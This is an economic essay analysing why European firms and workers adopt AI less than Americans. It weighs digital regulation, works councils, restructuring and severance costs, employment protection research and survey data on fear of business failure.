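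He also cites Bruno Pellegrino and Luigi Zingales, who found that Italian firms often promoted managers for loyalty instead of merit. They argued that this was a sensible response to Italian conditions, such as the difficulty of enforcing contracts. Garicano concludes that solving the problem will be much harder than repealing the AI Act or the GDPR. That seems right, though his explanation still puts part of the blame on labour law. It also fits Italy better than Sweden, which protects jobs and still uses a lot of AI.

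### Could the law be what stops employers?

A German bank's lawyers might advise against using ChatGPT because customers' data could end up in it. The bank's employees would then say in a survey that their employer does not encourage AI. The decomposition would attribute their low use to a lack of encouragement, although the cause was the GDPR, or at least the lawyers' reading of it.

Both economists who discussed the paper at its presentation in March 2026 raised versions of this problem. In *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, Sadun (2026) asked whether employers who don't encourage AI are adapting sensibly to labour law, regulation and available skills, or have internal problems such as poor information and resistance to change. Sadun, who has worked on management for two decades, leans towards internal problems but left the question open. In *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, Demirer (2026) listed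 regulatory cost among the possible causes, citing his own research on how the GDPR affected cloud computing.

Having to consult employees could also hold employers back. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor how they work. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court ruled that a company did not need this agreement to let staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. An employer that buys licences and can see the records of use would need it. German law therefore makes it easier for employers to let staff use their own AI accounts than to provide AI tools, and workers use AI more when their employer provides it. In France, a court in Nanterre made a company suspend AI tools in February 2025 because it had begun to use them before it finished consulting employees.

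No study seems to have measured how much such consultation slows the use of AI. The pattern across countries suggests that consultation is not decisive. Dutch works councils have a right to advise on important new technology, and Swedish employers have to negotiate with unions before major changes, yet both countries are among Europe's leaders in AI use.

Europeans also use generative AI less than Americans outside work, where works councils and compliance departments have no control. This is another reason to doubt that workplace law explains the whole gap in AI use. According to Demirer, 61% of the Americans surveyed used generative AI outside work, compared with 43% to 55% in the European countries. Some of this private gap could still come from work, because people who learn to use AI in their jobs may go on using it at home.

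If legal risk does hold employers back, the gap should be widest where the law is strictest. Human resources is a good place to look. The AI Act and the GDPR are both strict about software that judges applicants or staff, and works councils take a close interest in it. The European Investment Bank's *EIB Investment Survey 2025* (2025) asked firms that use AI which parts of the business they use it in:

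| Use of AI, among firms that use it | US | EU | US ÷ EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources | 48% | 19% | 2.5 |
| Marketing and sales | 67% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Customer service | 47% | 31% | 1.5 |
| Internal processes | 84% | 60% | 1.4 |
| Product development | 21% | 25% | 0.8 |

The American lead is largest in human resources, as one would expect if regulation explained the gap. European firms are slightly ahead in product development, which usually involves less personal data. This pattern is some of the better evidence that regulation affects what European firms do with AI.

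This evidence is still thin. The American figures probably come from around 300 firms. The AI Act's duties for recruitment software do not apply yet, so any regulatory effect would have to come from the GDPR, labour law or caution about future rules. Firms may have counted harmless uses, such as writing job advertisements. American firms also lead clearly in marketing, where most of the work is probably writing and few rules prevent firms from using a chatbot to write slogans. A legal obstacle specific to human resources could explain why the ratio there is 2.5 instead of 1.5, but not why it is 1.5 elsewhere.

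### French firms that stop at 49 employees

Regulation can directly influence firm size, which is part of the composition effect. French employers take on many duties when they reach 50 employees, such as sharing profits with staff, giving the works council wider powers and preparing a formal plan before large layoffs. Many firms stay just below the threshold.

Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023) to test how the duties affect innovation, measured by patents. Larger firms are normally more likely to patent, but the share of firms with patents falls sharply just below 50 employees. The economists also found that firms usually innovate more when their markets grow for reasons outside their control. Firms just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because growing would have taken them past it.

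They then used a model to estimate that the duties reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%. The lost innovation consists of small improvements. To cross the threshold, a firm needs an idea good enough to justify the cost, so the duties do not reduce breakthroughs in the same way.

This is much closer to causal evidence than anything in the worker surveys, because firms with 48 and 52 employees are otherwise similar. But it concerns the effect of labour rules on patents, not the effect of digital regulation on AI use. France has also relaxed the rule since then, and from 2020 many of the duties apply only to firms that have stayed above the threshold for five years.

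Rules like these may keep firms small, but that probably explains little of the gap in AI use. Large employers do use AI more: in the US, 53% of workers in establishments with more than 250 employees use it, compared with 26% in those with fewer than ten. But a firm that hires its 50th employee changes Europe's rate very little. Even if size caused the whole difference in use, about 4% of all European workers would have to move from the smallest workplaces to the largest to raise the rate by one percentage point.

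Bick and colleagues found no systematic American lead in AI use among establishments with fewer than ten employees. If compliance costs were the main obstacle in Europe, the gap should be large there, because a tiny company has no legal department and cannot spread the fixed costs across a large business. Such companies may, however, use tools like ChatGPT without seeking legal advice. Either way, the gap appears only in larger workplaces, which fits consultation rules and management better than the cost of complying with digital law.

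### The same rules, very different results

The text of the GDPR and the AI Act can't explain the large and growing differences in AI use between member states. In 2026, 59% of Danish firms with more than ten employees used AI, according to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). The German figure is 37%, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026). The Romanian figure was 5.2% in 2025.

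Danish use was 15% in 2023 and nearly quadrupled while the EU passed the AI Act and started to apply it. The law evidently did not stop Danish firms from adopting AI, although it may have slowed them.

Romania is much poorer than Denmark, and firms in richer countries use more AI throughout Europe. Belgium and France are a fairer comparison because they are neighbours with similar incomes. In the European Investment Bank's survey, 51% of Belgian firms used generative AI, but only 24% of French ones did. The bank interviewed an average of about 450 firms per EU country, so a difference of 27 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

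Comparisons like this cannot detect an effect that the common rules have equally in every member state. If the rules reduce AI use by ten points everywhere, then without them Denmark would be at 69% and Germany at 47%, but the difference between the two would still be 22 points.

In the bank's survey, where EU and US firms answered the same question, 66% of Finnish firms, 58% of Danish firms and 55% of Dutch firms used generative AI, compared with 36% of American firms. If EU law greatly reduced AI use everywhere, Finland would need an even larger advantage to offset it. Finland does have good schools and high trust in public institutions, so a modest effect across the EU is quite possible, but one large enough to explain the gap in worker use is harder to believe.

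EU countries can also enforce the same rules differently. National authorities supervise local employers, and the GDPR lets each country add its own rules on employees' data. Italy's authority went further than the others when it forced ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks in 2023. Italy now has the lowest use of generative AI at work among the countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. A four-week interruption can hardly have caused that three years later, but employers may have remembered it. Differences in enforcement could therefore explain some of the variation in AI use within the EU, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

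Europe was also late with earlier technologies. Demirer points out that American retailers adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years before European ones, and this was long before the GDPR. He also mentions driverless taxis, which operated commercially in the US by 2020 but were not authorised in Germany until 2025. Regulation can delay driverless taxis directly because they need official permission to carry passengers. Most office uses of AI, like barcodes, need no such permission.

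### What firms say about obstacles

European firms often cite the law as a reason for not using AI, but they cite a lack of skills more often. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, the Bulgarian chamber of commerce, gives the EU results of Eurostat's 2025 survey. Of the firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% concerns about data protection (firms could give more than one reason). Only 18% said that AI was not useful to them.

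These figures cover only the firms Eurostat asked, which had considered AI but did not use it and made up 11.1% of all firms. Firms worried about legal consequences were therefore about 6% of all firms. If every one of them had used AI, the share of EU firms using it would have risen from 20% to 26%. Many would still have lacked the expertise, so clearer law alone would probably have raised the share by less.

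Nearly 70% of EU firms had neither used AI nor considered it. Some may have ruled it out after reading about fines, but most had probably not thought about AI enough to worry about the law. They are more likely to lack awareness or skills, or to be in a business that has little use for AI.

Legal concerns are more common among large firms. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that 9.3% of all EU firms with at least 250 employees named data protection as a reason for not using AI. About 45% of firms that size did not use AI, so roughly one in five of these non-users cited data protection, compared with about 7% of non-users of all sizes. This fits the idea that legal risk mainly holds back larger employers, which have lawyers to consult and more to lose.

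Such surveys need careful interpretation, because a high number of complaints may be a sign of interest in AI. Among medium-sized firms, those in Denmark were the most likely to name a lack of expertise, at 15.4%, and those in Finland were third, at 14.0%. Markeviciute sees this as self-criticism by the leading countries. A simpler explanation is that more Danish and Finnish firms have considered AI, and only firms that have considered it can give reasons for deciding against it.

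Eurostat does not survey American firms, so its figures cannot show whether European firms worry about the law more than American ones do. The European Investment Bank surveys both, but asks about obstacles to investment in general. In its *EIB Investment Survey 2024*, EU firms were more likely than American ones to call business regulation a major obstacle.

But American firms complain about regulation too. In 2024, 74% of them called business regulation a major or minor obstacle. Draghi, using an earlier round of the bank's survey, reported that more than 60% of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle. In 2024, 68% of American firms also called labour market rules an obstacle, even though they can dismiss staff far more easily than most European employers can. People seem to judge rules against what they are used to or what they would like.

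The European Investment Bank also asked EU firms how much it costs them to meet regulatory requirements. In the 2025 results, the cost was 1.1% of turnover overall and 1.8% for small and medium-sized firms. These figures are more informative than yes-or-no answers about whether regulation is a problem, but they cover every kind of rule, from food safety to tax forms. Without a comparable American figure, it is impossible to tell how much of the cost is specific to Europe.

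American answers also changed very quickly. By 2025, only 58% of American firms called business regulation an obstacle, and 54% said so of labour rules, according to the European Investment Bank. Some federal policy had changed with the new administration, but most state and local rules had not, and the burden on an ordinary firm is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. In the same survey, firms that were pessimistic about the political and regulatory climate outnumbered optimistic ones by 22 percentage points in 2024, but by only five in 2025. The answers probably reflect who is in government as well as what the rules require.

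## How does the cost of closing a failed project affect investment?

When a large German company gives up on a project and dismisses the staff, it pays about 31 months' salary per employee, compared with about seven at a large American company. These estimates come from *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025) by two French entrepreneurs, Coatanlem and Coste, who consider the difference a main reason why Europe is weak in technology. New technologies often fail, so a company that pays heavily for every failure may earn more by improving the products it already sells. Coatanlem and Coste therefore see European caution as a sensible business decision.

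Draghi wrote in his 2024 report that restructuring costs put EU companies at a "huge disadvantage" in highly innovative sectors. Coatanlem and Coste say he was following their recommendations, so his statement is not independent support. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, cited their figures at a business summit in November 2025, according to Science|Business. They thank Lamy in their paper as a donor to the foundations that supported the research.

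### Where the 31 months come from

Listed companies have to report what they spend on restructuring, but they rarely break it down by country. Coatanlem and Coste therefore took job cuts that the EU agency Eurofound had recorded by country and looked up their costs in company accounts. In May 2024, for example, the chipmaker Infineon announced 500 job cuts in Germany and reported a cost of €140 million, or €280,000 per job. Its average gross salary was €67,000, so this was about 50 months' salary per job.

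They examined about 250 plans, each with more than 100 job cuts. They excluded plans whose staff costs they could not isolate and gave larger plans more weight in the averages. The averages are based on roughly 140 plans, according to their country-by-country account.

| Country | Plans used | Months of salary per job cut |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | A handful | 2.5 |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 |
| United States | 22 | 7 |
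| Sweden | 16 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 |
| Germany | 18 | 31 |
| Netherlands | 17 | 31 |
| France | 15 | 38 |
| Italy | 16 | 52 |
| Spain | 12 | 63 |

The cost gap between the US and the large European countries is probably real. The best evidence comes from the French pipe maker Vallourec, which published unusually detailed figures. For each job it cut, it paid 38 months' salary in France, 39 and later 25 in Germany, and 2.3 in the US. Because these figures all come from one company, differences between industries cannot explain the gap.

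The lowest and highest figures are less reliable. The Danish average includes several companies that reported no restructuring cost, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which cut 1,300 jobs in 2018. Two Danish companies that reported a cost paid 2.5 and 6.7 months' salary per person. The Swiss average relies partly on the worldwide job cuts at UBS after it took over Credit Suisse. In Italy and Spain, banks and former state monopolies dominate the sample. Telefónica paid more than nine years' salary per person in 2021, in a plan for long-serving employees aged 55 or over. Coatanlem and Coste suspect that their Italian figure is too high, because they have usually seen costs of 24 to 30 months' salary there.

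They also include bonuses and shares in American pay, and these are a much smaller part of pay in Europe. This makes American severance look smaller when they convert it to months of pay. The effect cannot explain a gap as wide as Vallourec's, but the exact ratio between the two continents is uncertain.

The estimated ratio has already shrunk. A year earlier, Coatanlem and Coste (2024), in *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation*, put restructuring costs in Western Europe at about ten times the American level, based on a few layoffs at American technology companies and their own experience. Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* gives Coste's estimates at the time as two to four months in the US, 24 in France and 30 in Germany. The later, larger American sample added older companies with unions and long-serving staff, such as Verizon at 15 months and Paramount at 16. The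 American figure roughly doubled while the German one hardly moved, so German costs are now estimated at about 4.4 times the American level and French costs at 5.4 times. For technology companies alone, the ratio may still be close to ten, because young American ones typically pay only three to five months.

### Why closing a project costs so much

A German company with more than ten employees usually can't just dismiss the team whose project failed. It has to compare people in similar jobs by age, length of service, family obligations and disability, and first dismiss those who least need protection on these criteria. For larger cuts, it must also negotiate a "social plan" with the works council to set the compensation. When Opel closed its factory in Bochum, the plan cost €552 million for 3,300 employees, according to Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn't have a Tesla* (2026).

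In France, the labour administration can reject a large company's plan for job cuts, and courts can later rule that the company had no good economic reason for them. The tyre maker Continental had to pay 680 former employees up to three years' salary because a court considered the finances of the whole group. A profitable company that ends one failed experiment may therefore be unable to justify the dismissals, because the rest of the business is doing too well.

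Closing a project also takes time. Coatanlem and Coste found that companies with plans to cut jobs in Germany expected to need 4.3 years on average, weighted toward larger plans. Only 11% expected to finish within a year. The sample covered about 170 plans, most with at least 500 job cuts. Meta, by contrast, announced 10,000 job cuts in March 2023 and had carried out most of them by May. It then hired roughly as many engineers while spending heavily on AI. A German competitor might still have been negotiating its cuts when Meta's new team was in place.

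Companies choose some of these delays. The steelmaker Salzgitter announced in 2023 that it would cut 500 to 800 jobs over ten years through early retirement alone, although it expected 30% of its staff to retire by 2030 anyway. So the figures reflect company habits and union agreements as well as the law. Coatanlem and Coste accept this and count works councils, courts and bargaining customs as part of employment protection. A new statute might therefore reduce the cost less than they hope.

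### Why the burden falls on risky projects

Suppose that a project costs 100 and has a yearly payroll of 50. If it fails, the company dismisses everyone. The payoff from success has to cover the project's cost and the expected cost of closing it:

payoff needed = (cost + chance of failure × closing cost) ÷ chance of success

At a payroll of 50 a year, closing a failed project costs the American company seven months' pay, or about 29, and the German company 31 months' pay, or about 129. With a 20% chance of success, the American company needs a payoff of (100 + 0.8 × 29) ÷ 0.2, or about 617, to break even. The German company needs about 1,017.

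| Chance of success | Payoff needed, US | Payoff needed, Germany | Extra needed in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 617 | 1,017 | 65% |
| 50% | 229 | 329 | 44% |
| 80% | 132 | 157 | 19% |

A German company can probably find the extra 19% on a safe project through skilled staff or a good reputation, but the extra 65% on a risky one is much harder to find. This could explain why Europe does well in cars and chemicals but poorly in software. European taxes or energy prices in general cannot easily explain that difference.

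Coatanlem and Coste give an example of a company with five software projects that cost €20 million each. One succeeds and is worth €400 million, and the other four fail. With American closing costs of €19 million per failure, the company makes €224 million. With German closing costs of €85 million per failure, it loses €40 million. The result depends heavily on how many people work on a project when it fails.

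But the €85 million is the cost of closing a business with €100 million in revenue and an annual wage bill of about €40 million. Few projects that have cost only €20 million employ as many people as such a business. If the four projects failed at a tenth of that size, the German company would make €266 million and the American one €292 million. Easy dismissal therefore matters most to companies that hire thousands of people before they know whether an idea works, as Meta did for its virtual reality "metaverse", and much less to companies that can test the idea with a small team.

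Severance matters less for frontier AI because so much of the money goes on chips rather than staff. If the yearly payroll in the first example were 5 instead of 50, a German company with a 20% chance of success would need a payoff only about 8% higher than an American company would. Severance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Europe has so few frontier models, unless it has kept Europe from having the large technology companies that can pay for them.

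Coatanlem and Coste also ran a simulation with 20 years of revenue figures, mostly from American companies. Starting from a profit margin of 10%, they calculated what would remain after restructuring at American and German costs. For software companies, the margin was 9.2% with American costs and 6.5% with German ones. For drug and biotech companies, the margins were 8.6% and 3.5%, but for carmakers they were within a percentage point of each other. The simulation assumes how companies cut staff when revenue falls and calculates the cost. It shows that companies have a motive to avoid risky industries, but not that they do so. Coatanlem and Coste therefore go too far when they describe it as strong causal evidence.

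### What economists predicted, and what they found

*Employment protection, international specialization, and innovation* (Saint-Paul, 1997) models two trading countries, one of which makes dismissal expensive. Demand for a new product is uncertain, so companies first make it where they can dismiss people cheaply, and production moves to the other country once the product is established. In the model, higher firing costs need not reduce research in a country that doesn't trade, because their effect depends on whether research is riskier than production.

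*Employment Protection and High-Tech Aversion* (Samaniego, 2006) reaches a similar conclusion, but in its model dismissal costs do harm even when no project has failed. A factory or office gradually falls behind the best technology and sheds staff as it does. The faster technology improves, the more often the employer has to pay for dismissals, so countries with high firing costs specialise in industries where technology changes slowly.

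Multinationals are a good test of these models because they can choose where to put each kind of work. Griffith and Macartney (2014), in *Employment Protection Legislation, Multinational Firms, and Innovation*, found that multinationals produced more patents in countries with strict employment protection, but placed their more technologically advanced innovation in countries with weaker protection. This fits the theory well, and it is evidence against the simpler claim that job protection reduces innovation.

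Employment protection should do the most harm in industries that often lay people off. *Employment protection and industry innovation* (2017) compared industries within OECD countries and found that stricter protection did reduce innovation more in those industries.

European countries protect workers partly through dismissal rules and partly through unemployment benefits and similar spending. *Labor Regulations and European Venture Capital* (Ant Bozkaya and William Kerr, 2014) found that venture capital grew more strongly between 1990 and 2008 in countries that relied more on benefits, especially in industries where employment fluctuates a lot. The form of protection mattered more than the amount. These countries also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that Europe could avoid stagnation without making workers as insecure as they are in the United States.

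Coatanlem and Coste's own evidence on investment is weaker. They plotted each country's restructuring cost against its technology and biotech companies' research spending as a share of GDP, and found that the cost accounted for 93% of the variation. With about ten countries, a few can determine the result. Denmark and Switzerland are at the top largely because of drug companies such as Novo Nordisk, Roche and Novartis, and the data count a company's worldwide research in its home country. Their position is therefore little evidence about software or AI. Even so, Coatanlem and Coste calculate from this relationship that cheaper restructuring could add €300 billion a year to European research spending.

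They also point to Denmark, where private research spending rose by 125% in the eight years after a labour market reform in 1994, compared with 40% in Germany and 60% in the US. But Finland did as well as Denmark without such a reform, helped by the rise of Nokia. The Danish reform mostly changed benefits and training, and employers could already dismiss people fairly easily, so cheaper dismissal cannot explain the rise in research spending.

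### Why did protection help in the United States?

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from America, where most employers can dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason. From the 1970s onwards, courts in many states introduced exceptions in different years, which lets economists compare the states. In *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation* (2014), Viral Acharya, Ramin Baghai and Krishnamurthy Subramanian found that after courts limited dismissal, companies produced more patents, and more influential ones, and more new companies started up.

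The proposed explanation is that inventors take a risk too. An engineer might spend three years on an idea, only for her employer to dismiss her just before her shares are due and keep the whole profit. If she expects that, she will work on something safer. The exception with the clearest effect was the one that prevents this by forbidding dismissal in bad faith.

Unlike a German social plan, the bad-faith rule still lets an American company close a whole division in a few weeks, because a failed project is an honest reason for dismissal. The courts therefore protected inventors from being cheated without making it expensive to close a failed project. The result for the bad-faith rule doesn't show that 31 months' severance would encourage innovation, nor do Coatanlem and Coste's figures show that a ban on dismissal in bad faith would harm it.

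Innovation could also rise across a state while its weaker companies found it harder to catch up. *Employment Protection and the Competitive Dynamics of Firm Innovation* used the same changes in state law but looked at companies that had fallen behind their competitors. After the courts limited dismissal, these companies produced fewer and less influential patents, mainly because they made fewer radical innovations. A company that is behind has to replace old skills with new ones, and even mild rules seem to slow it down. This is a concern for Europe, which is behind in AI.

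Job security probably also affects the kind of innovation companies produce. *What kind of innovation do you want to create?* (Wehrheim, 2026) describes an engineer who expects to stay at her company for a long time, so she masters its particular technologies and builds on them. This is valuable to a company that makes engines, but less valuable when electric motors replace those engines.

Acharya and his colleagues also compared countries over time and found that stricter dismissal laws went with more innovation, particularly in industries that innovate a lot, where Coatanlem and Coste's theory predicts the opposite. But they studied only five countries, so the result depends on a few legal changes, and they measured innovation by patents, which miss much of what software companies do. The industry study of OECD countries is broader, and its results point the other way. On balance, expensive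 dismissal probably discourages radical innovation, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Do closing costs matter for startups?

All the restructuring plans come from listed companies that cut more than 100 jobs, so they say little about a startup with 20 employees. Many countries exempt small companies from the strictest rules, and severance usually rises with length of service, which is short in a young company. If the startup goes bankrupt, its investors lose only what they put in. (A founder who has guaranteed the company's debts is in a different position, because personal bankruptcy law then matters.)

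Coatanlem and Coste argue that the cost of closing a business hurts startups indirectly. Venture investors often profit by selling a successful startup to a large company, and a European buyer has to consider what it would cost to close the business later. If buyers reduce their offers by half of the potential restructuring cost, the yearly return on European venture funds falls by about four percentage points. Between 1998 and 2022, the median fund returned 9.4% a year in the US and 4.4% in Europe, an actual difference of five points.

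This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect on sale prices is an assumption, and a smaller market or fewer stock market listings could produce the same five points. If severance explained four of them, only one would be left for all the other handicaps that Europeans complain about. A venture investor who commented on the Silicon Continent essay agreed that rigid rules do harm but did not think they made funds much more cautious, because a fund's returns depend on a few big successes.

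The same investor saw a different problem, which seems more plausible for startups. Severance can keep experienced people from joining them, even if the startups never have to pay it. After ten years at a large European company, an employee may be entitled to a life-changing sum if it dismisses her, but she gets nothing if she resigns to join a startup.

Limits on dismissal may also make it harder for small companies to borrow. *The Regressive Effects of Worker Protection* (2026), another study of the American state laws, found that these limits reduced smaller firms' access to credit and forced some of them to cut jobs or close, while larger firms borrowed more and grew. This is some of the better evidence that employment protection can hurt small firms, although it comes from a country where the rules are mild.

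### Dismissal rules and the use of AI

An insurer that buys an AI tool for its claims department takes little risk, because if the tool is useless, the insurer can cancel the subscription without dismissing anyone. Dismissal rules matter more if the tool works and the insurer wants to reorganise the department around it.

Recent research links strict employment protection to lower AI use but does not prove that one causes the other. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025 and found that industries with high staff turnover used less AI where hiring and firing rules were strict. *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton, European Commission, April 2026) found that companies in OECD countries with stricter protection used less AI, and that this pattern was clearest among large,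 established companies. The link was weaker for digital tools that a company can add without reorganising its staff, as one would expect if the cost of reorganising were the obstacle.

Comparisons between whole countries fit this pattern less well. Among Danish, Swedish, German and Italian firms, AI use falls in that order, down to 16.4% in Italy in 2025, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). This is the order we would expect from their restructuring costs. But German firms are also well ahead of the EU average despite a restructuring cost of 31 months, and the Netherlands, with the same cost, is among Europe's leaders. Sweden is also among the leaders, although its dismissal law is fairly strict on paper. Swedish companies still restructure fairly cheaply, perhaps because employers and unions there settle job cuts quickly.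 Dismissal costs may slow the use of AI, but skills and management seem to matter more.

### Loosening protection only for high earners

Coatanlem and Coste propose loosening employment protection for roughly the top 10% of earners, which in Germany means people who earn more than €6,079 a month before tax. Courts and officials could no longer block or delay the dismissal of these workers, and their severance would be lower. Everyone else would keep their present rights. Most researchers and engineers at large companies earn more than the threshold, and people like them usually find new work within months.

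Germany has done something similar for bankers. In 2019, hoping to attract banks from London after Brexit, it made it easier for large banks to dismiss highly paid staff whose decisions can put the bank at risk. This suggests such a rule can survive in German law, though a law for a few bankers is much easier to pass than one for a tenth of the workforce.

Silicon Continent points out that a salary threshold can leave an employee worse off after a raise. An engineer who earns €6,000 a month and gets a €200 raise that crosses the threshold would lose protection that might be worth many months' pay. Some people would refuse the raise, and some employers would offer it in order to remove the protection. Phasing protection out over a range of salaries would help, but would make the law more complicated.

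Company accounts rarely show who lost their jobs, so the 31-month figure is an average that includes factory workers close to retirement. Nobody knows what it costs to dismiss a 35-year-old German software engineer. Coatanlem and Coste want a confidential survey of companies that would separate the top 10% of earners from the rest, and governments would do well to wait for its results before changing the law. The European Commission has promised a study based on company data.

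Trade unions reject the whole approach. *Employment Protection Works* (2026), by TUAC, the committee that represents unions at the OECD, argues that Europe's shortage of AI investment comes mainly from weak capital markets and a less developed research environment. It adds that countries with very different dismissal rules often have similarly low AI investment. Job security also encourages workers to learn skills useful only to their current employer, and high turnover raises companies' recruitment and training costs. Unions have raised similar concerns about EU Inc, the planned EU-wide company form.

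TUAC is right that finance matters, and right to doubt that employment law is the key barrier. But it goes too far in saying that there is little evidence that weaker job protection would help. It cites an OECD study of Italy's 2015 reform, which made dismissal cheaper at companies with more than 15 employees. Productivity at those companies rose by an average of 1% a year over the next five years, while workers' share of income fell by up to 0.7%. TUAC concludes that employers took the gains, which is a serious objection on grounds of fairness but doesn't contradict the finding on productivity.

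Whether the proposal for high earners is fair depends on where the 31 months' salary goes. Coatanlem and Coste say that much of it is waste, such as the rent and wages a company keeps paying while it negotiates. If so, faster closures would save money without hurting anyone. But international accounting rules do not let companies include future operating losses in their restructuring provisions, so most of the reported cost probably goes to the people who leave. When SAP cut 3,479 jobs in Germany, nearly all of those who left took early retirement or a voluntary package. In that case, companies would save money from cheaper dismissal mainly by paying departing staff less, and the 31 months would not include the cost of delay.

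### What Denmark combines with easy dismissal

Denmark's system, known as flexicurity, protects people's incomes more than their particular jobs. A Danish employer has to give notice, explain the decision and inform employee representatives about large cuts, but courts do not question the business reasons. Collective agreements cover about 80% of employees and can add conditions, so unions still have a lot of influence.

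Members of an unemployment insurance fund can receive up to 90% of their previous pay for up to two years. The state also spends about 2% of GDP on retraining people and helping them find work. In Germany, people under 50 usually get benefits for only six to twelve months, at 60% or 67% of their previous after-tax pay.

Denmark caps the monthly unemployment benefit, so a well-paid engineer gets much less than 90% of her salary. Danish unemployment insurance therefore replaces the smallest share of income for the high earners whom Coatanlem and Coste want to make easier to dismiss. These workers may not need much help if they find new jobs quickly. Older specialists with outdated skills would have more difficulty, and Coatanlem and Coste suggest that collective agreements or individual contracts could still protect them. If many companies agreed to that, some of the cost of closing projects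 would return.

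## Do Europeans fear business failure more than Americans?

Americans fear business failure about as much as most Europeans do. In 2024, 44.4% of Americans who saw a good opportunity to start a business said fear of failure would stop them. The rate was 45.3% in Germany, 44.4% in Spain and 42.7% in France.

These figures come from the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor (GEM), a yearly survey that university teams run in about 50 countries. Each team interviews a random sample of at least 2,000 adults. People say whether they agree that there will be good opportunities to start a business in their area in the next six months, and whether they would hold back "for fear it might fail". The published rate counts only those who see good opportunities. Hill, Ionescu-Somers and colleagues (2025), in *GEM 2024/2025 Global Report*, give these results for 2024:

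| Country | See good opportunities | Deterred by fear, among those who see them | See opportunities and are not deterred, among all adults | Starting or running a new business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59.3% | 44.4% | 33% | 19.3% |
| United Kingdom | 49.5% | 57.0% | 21% | 14.2% |
| Switzerland | 48.7% | 37.3% | 31% | 9.9% |
| Germany | 42.7% | 45.3% | 23% | 9.8% |
| Italy | 35.2% | 49.5% | 18% | 9.6% |
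| France | 42.8% | 42.7% | 25% | 8.7% |
| Sweden | 66.2% | 45.5% | 36% | 8.4% |
| Spain | 29.3% | 44.4% | 16% | 7.2% |
| Poland | 73.7% | 51.8% | 36% | 2.5% |

(The fourth column follows from the two before it. In the US, for example, 55.6% of the 59.3% who see opportunities are not deterred, which is 33% of all adults.)

With samples of 2,000, a difference of four or five percentage points in the fear rate could easily be due to chance. By that standard, only the UK and Poland have clearly higher rates than the US, and only Switzerland has a clearly lower one. Italy is borderline.

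The simple average across the 18 EU countries in the survey was 47.3%, about three points above the American rate. More than a third of that difference comes from Romania, where the rate was 67.4%. Thirteen countries were above the US, four were below it, and Spain was level. So Americans may be slightly less fearful than people in the typical EU country, but the difference is small compared with the differences among EU countries.

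The American rate fell slightly in 2025, according to Kelley, Shay and colleagues (2026), in *GEM USA Report 2025-2026*.

### How the answer depends on who is counted

GEM's usual fear-of-failure rate counts only people who see good opportunities to start a business, which excludes seven in ten Spaniards. The remaining three in ten are probably more confident than those excluded, so the rate likely understates fear of failure in Spain.

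GEM's figures for all adults are less favourable to the US. In 2022, 55.1% of American adults said fear of failure would stop them from starting a business, according to *Global Entrepreneurship Monitor 2022* (2023) by RKW Kompetenzzentrum, a German centre that supports small firms. This share was higher than in France (49.6%), Sweden (45.5%), Austria (43.7%), Switzerland (41.9%), Norway (39.3%) and the Netherlands (33.3%), but lower than in Poland, Spain and the UK (all between 57% and 60%).

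Some figures for fear of failure cover the whole population, and others cover only people who see opportunities. In Capital Riesgo's *Spain's entrepreneurial ecosystem continues to strengthen*, fear of failure is an obstacle for 55% of Spaniards in 2025, the same share as among all American adults in 2022. The American figure of 44.4% is not comparable because it covers only people who see opportunities. The choice of measure matters less for Germany in 2024, where 49% of respondents reported fear of failure, according to Global Entrepreneurship Monitor's *Significant Increase in German Early-Stage Entrepreneurship, According to Latest National Report*, against 45.3% of those who saw opportunities.

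Another measure is the share of all adults who see a business opportunity but don't pursue it because they fear failure. This share is 26% in the United States, 19% in Germany and 13% in Spain. The American figure is higher only because more Americans see an opportunity.

### Does fear explain why fewer Europeans start businesses?

Americans do start businesses at a higher rate than Europeans. GEM counts anyone who is putting time or money into setting up a business, or who owns and runs one that has paid wages for less than three and a half years. In 2024 that was 19.3% of American adults, compared with a simple average of 8.9% in the 18 EU countries. Estonia had the highest rate of the 18, at 13.4%.

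Fear of failure explains almost none of this gap in Germany. If Germans who see opportunities were as fearful as Americans, the German startup rate would go from 9.8% to about 10%, assuming that startups rise in proportion to the number of people who see opportunities and are not deterred. On the same assumption, the rate would be about 13.6% if Germans saw opportunities as often as Americans but were as fearful as they are now. Optimism about the local economy therefore seems to matter much more than fear, though more than half of the German gap with the US would remain even if the two countries were equal on both.

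In the UK, by contrast, the same calculation suggests that lowering fear to the American level would raise the startup rate from 14.2% to about 18.4%, closing most of the gap. The calculation is crude, because some people who say fear would stop them have no serious plan to start a business. But it suggests fear could be a real handicap in Britain and a minor one in Germany, France or Spain.

Sweden and Poland are harder to explain. In both countries, at least as large a share of adults as in the US see an opportunity and are not deterred by fear, yet Swedes start businesses less than half as often as Americans and Poles about an eighth as often. Over 78% of Swedes and 83% of Poles also think it is easy to start a business in their country, compared with 57% of Americans. So neither fear of failure nor a belief that red tape makes it hard to start explains the gap. Perhaps Swedes and Poles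 have good jobs they would rather keep.

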